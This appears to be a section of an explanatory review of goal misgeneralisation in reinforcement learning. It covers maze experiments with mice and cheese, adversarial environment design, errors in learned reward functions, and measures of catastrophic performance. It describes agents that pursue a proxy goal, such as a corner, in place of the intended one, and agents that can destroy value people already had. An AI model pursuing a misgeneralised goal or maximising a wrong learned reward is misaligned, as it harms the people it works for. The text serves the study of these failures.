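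An agent in this position may still behave consistently. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, then put them in mazes with two objects. Training didn't specify which to choose, but the agents' choices were fairly consistent. A model that gave each object a single score correctly predicted an agent's more frequent choice in about 90% of held-out pairs. Shape usually mattered more than colour. Preferences from a first stage of training also persisted after a second stage with a different target, so a designer who adds distinguishing contexts late in training should check whether the old goal still affects behaviour elsewhere.

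The adversary can sometimes create the missing contexts itself. In the main experiments, ACCEL's edits never moved the cheese, so they could not turn a non-distinguishing maze into a distinguishing one. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues allowed edits that moved the cheese, ACCEL prevented goal misgeneralisation even when the original training mix contained no distinguishing mazes. ACCEL needed no information about which goal was the proxy, but someone had to include the cheese's position among the features it could edit.

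Training on a partial range of contexts may not be enough. In another test, the distinguishing mazes in training had cheese only within a small square around the top-left corner, while the test mazes had it anywhere. Regret-based training helped in some cases, but domain randomisation did badly whatever the size of the square. The theorem gives no guarantee here, because the test included contexts the adversary could not choose.

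Inspecting the policy may show what is missing. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) trains policies as decision trees, which people can read. In one case study, the goal was always in the top-right corner of a grid and the lava never moved. The tree showed that the agent had learned the wrong goal, and a revised policy solved mazes with the goal and lava in random places. This works only if the policy is simple enough to read, which a large neural network usually is not.

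These experiments all used small grids, where designers can easily list what might vary. Abdel Sadek and colleagues cite earlier work by Lauro Langosco and colleagues on CoinRun, a platform game, in which ordinary training avoided goal misgeneralisation when 2% of the training levels were distinguishing. That experiment did not use an adversary, and the threshold may be quite different in other games. Mead and colleagues point out that in 3D games and robotics it is harder to tell how each setting affects what the agent sees. They suggest using a learned model of the world to generate training experience directly, but such a model would also have to produce realistic distinguishing contexts.

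### When the reward is wrong in rare contexts

Training in contexts that distinguish the two goals helps only if the reward in those contexts is correct. In the mazes, the designer's rule rewards the agent for reaching the cheese wherever it is. If the agent instead learns the reward from people's feedback, the reward may be least accurate in the contexts that matter most, because people have seldom given feedback on them.

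Suppose a learned reward function rewards the mouse for reaching the corner. It is correct whenever the cheese is in the corner, so its average error is small if only 1% of the test data comes from other mazes. But a mouse that maximises it can have a regret of nearly 1 under the true reward. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri et al., 2025) proves that a low enough average error guarantees low worst-case regret, but also that for any fixed level of error, there are realistic data distributions under which regret can still be high.

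An adversary cannot correct this mistake, because it calculates regret from the same reward. By that measure, the corner-seeking mouse has no regret in any maze, while the cheese-seeking mouse has some. The guarantee of low worst-case regret then works against the designer, because it requires the policy to go to the corner in every maze where it can. Average-case training on the wrong reward would at least allow some other behaviour in rare mazes.

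Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that future methods could treat the goal as uncertain in rare contexts. One way to do this is with the feasible reward sets discussed earlier, which allow a good compromise in some mazes. In Cheese in the Corner, the mouse can visit the corner first and then fetch the cheese. If this adds 20 steps, it loses only about 0.02 under the cheese reward and nothing under the corner reward. In Cheese on a Dish, the episode ends when the mouse reaches either the cheese or the dish, so it can't get both. If they are equally valuable and equally close, the best the mouse can do until someone tells it which one matters is choose at random, with a worst-case regret of about half the reward.

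### Lost reward and actual harm

*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) criticises regret for a different reason, which is that it does not separate an agent that does less good than it could from one that does harm. Regret measures only the shortfall from the best possible outcome. A mouse that sits in an empty corner has a regret of nearly 1 but leaves the cheese as it was. Another agent with the same regret might have made things much worse than if nobody had used it.

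They therefore compare an agent with two other reference points. The baseline value is the value of what would happen without the agent. The orthogonal value is the value of a very simple course of events unrelated to human preferences. In a Minecraft world where someone has spent years building a city, such a course of events might leave a random arrangement of blocks or empty air. The further an agent's performance falls from the baseline value towards the orthogonal value, the more catastrophic it is. In their grid example, the baseline value is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0, so an agent that achieves 3.9 has undone half of what people had gained.

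This criticism has less force when worst-case regret is very small. If the agent can choose to do nothing, and doing nothing leaves the world as it would be without the agent, the best attainable value is at least the baseline. An agent whose regret is at most 0.01 in every context then never does more than 0.01 worse than the baseline. The criticism matters more under partial observation, where irreducible regret may be large. Two policies can then have the same worst-case regret even though one misses a benefit and the other destroys something people already had.
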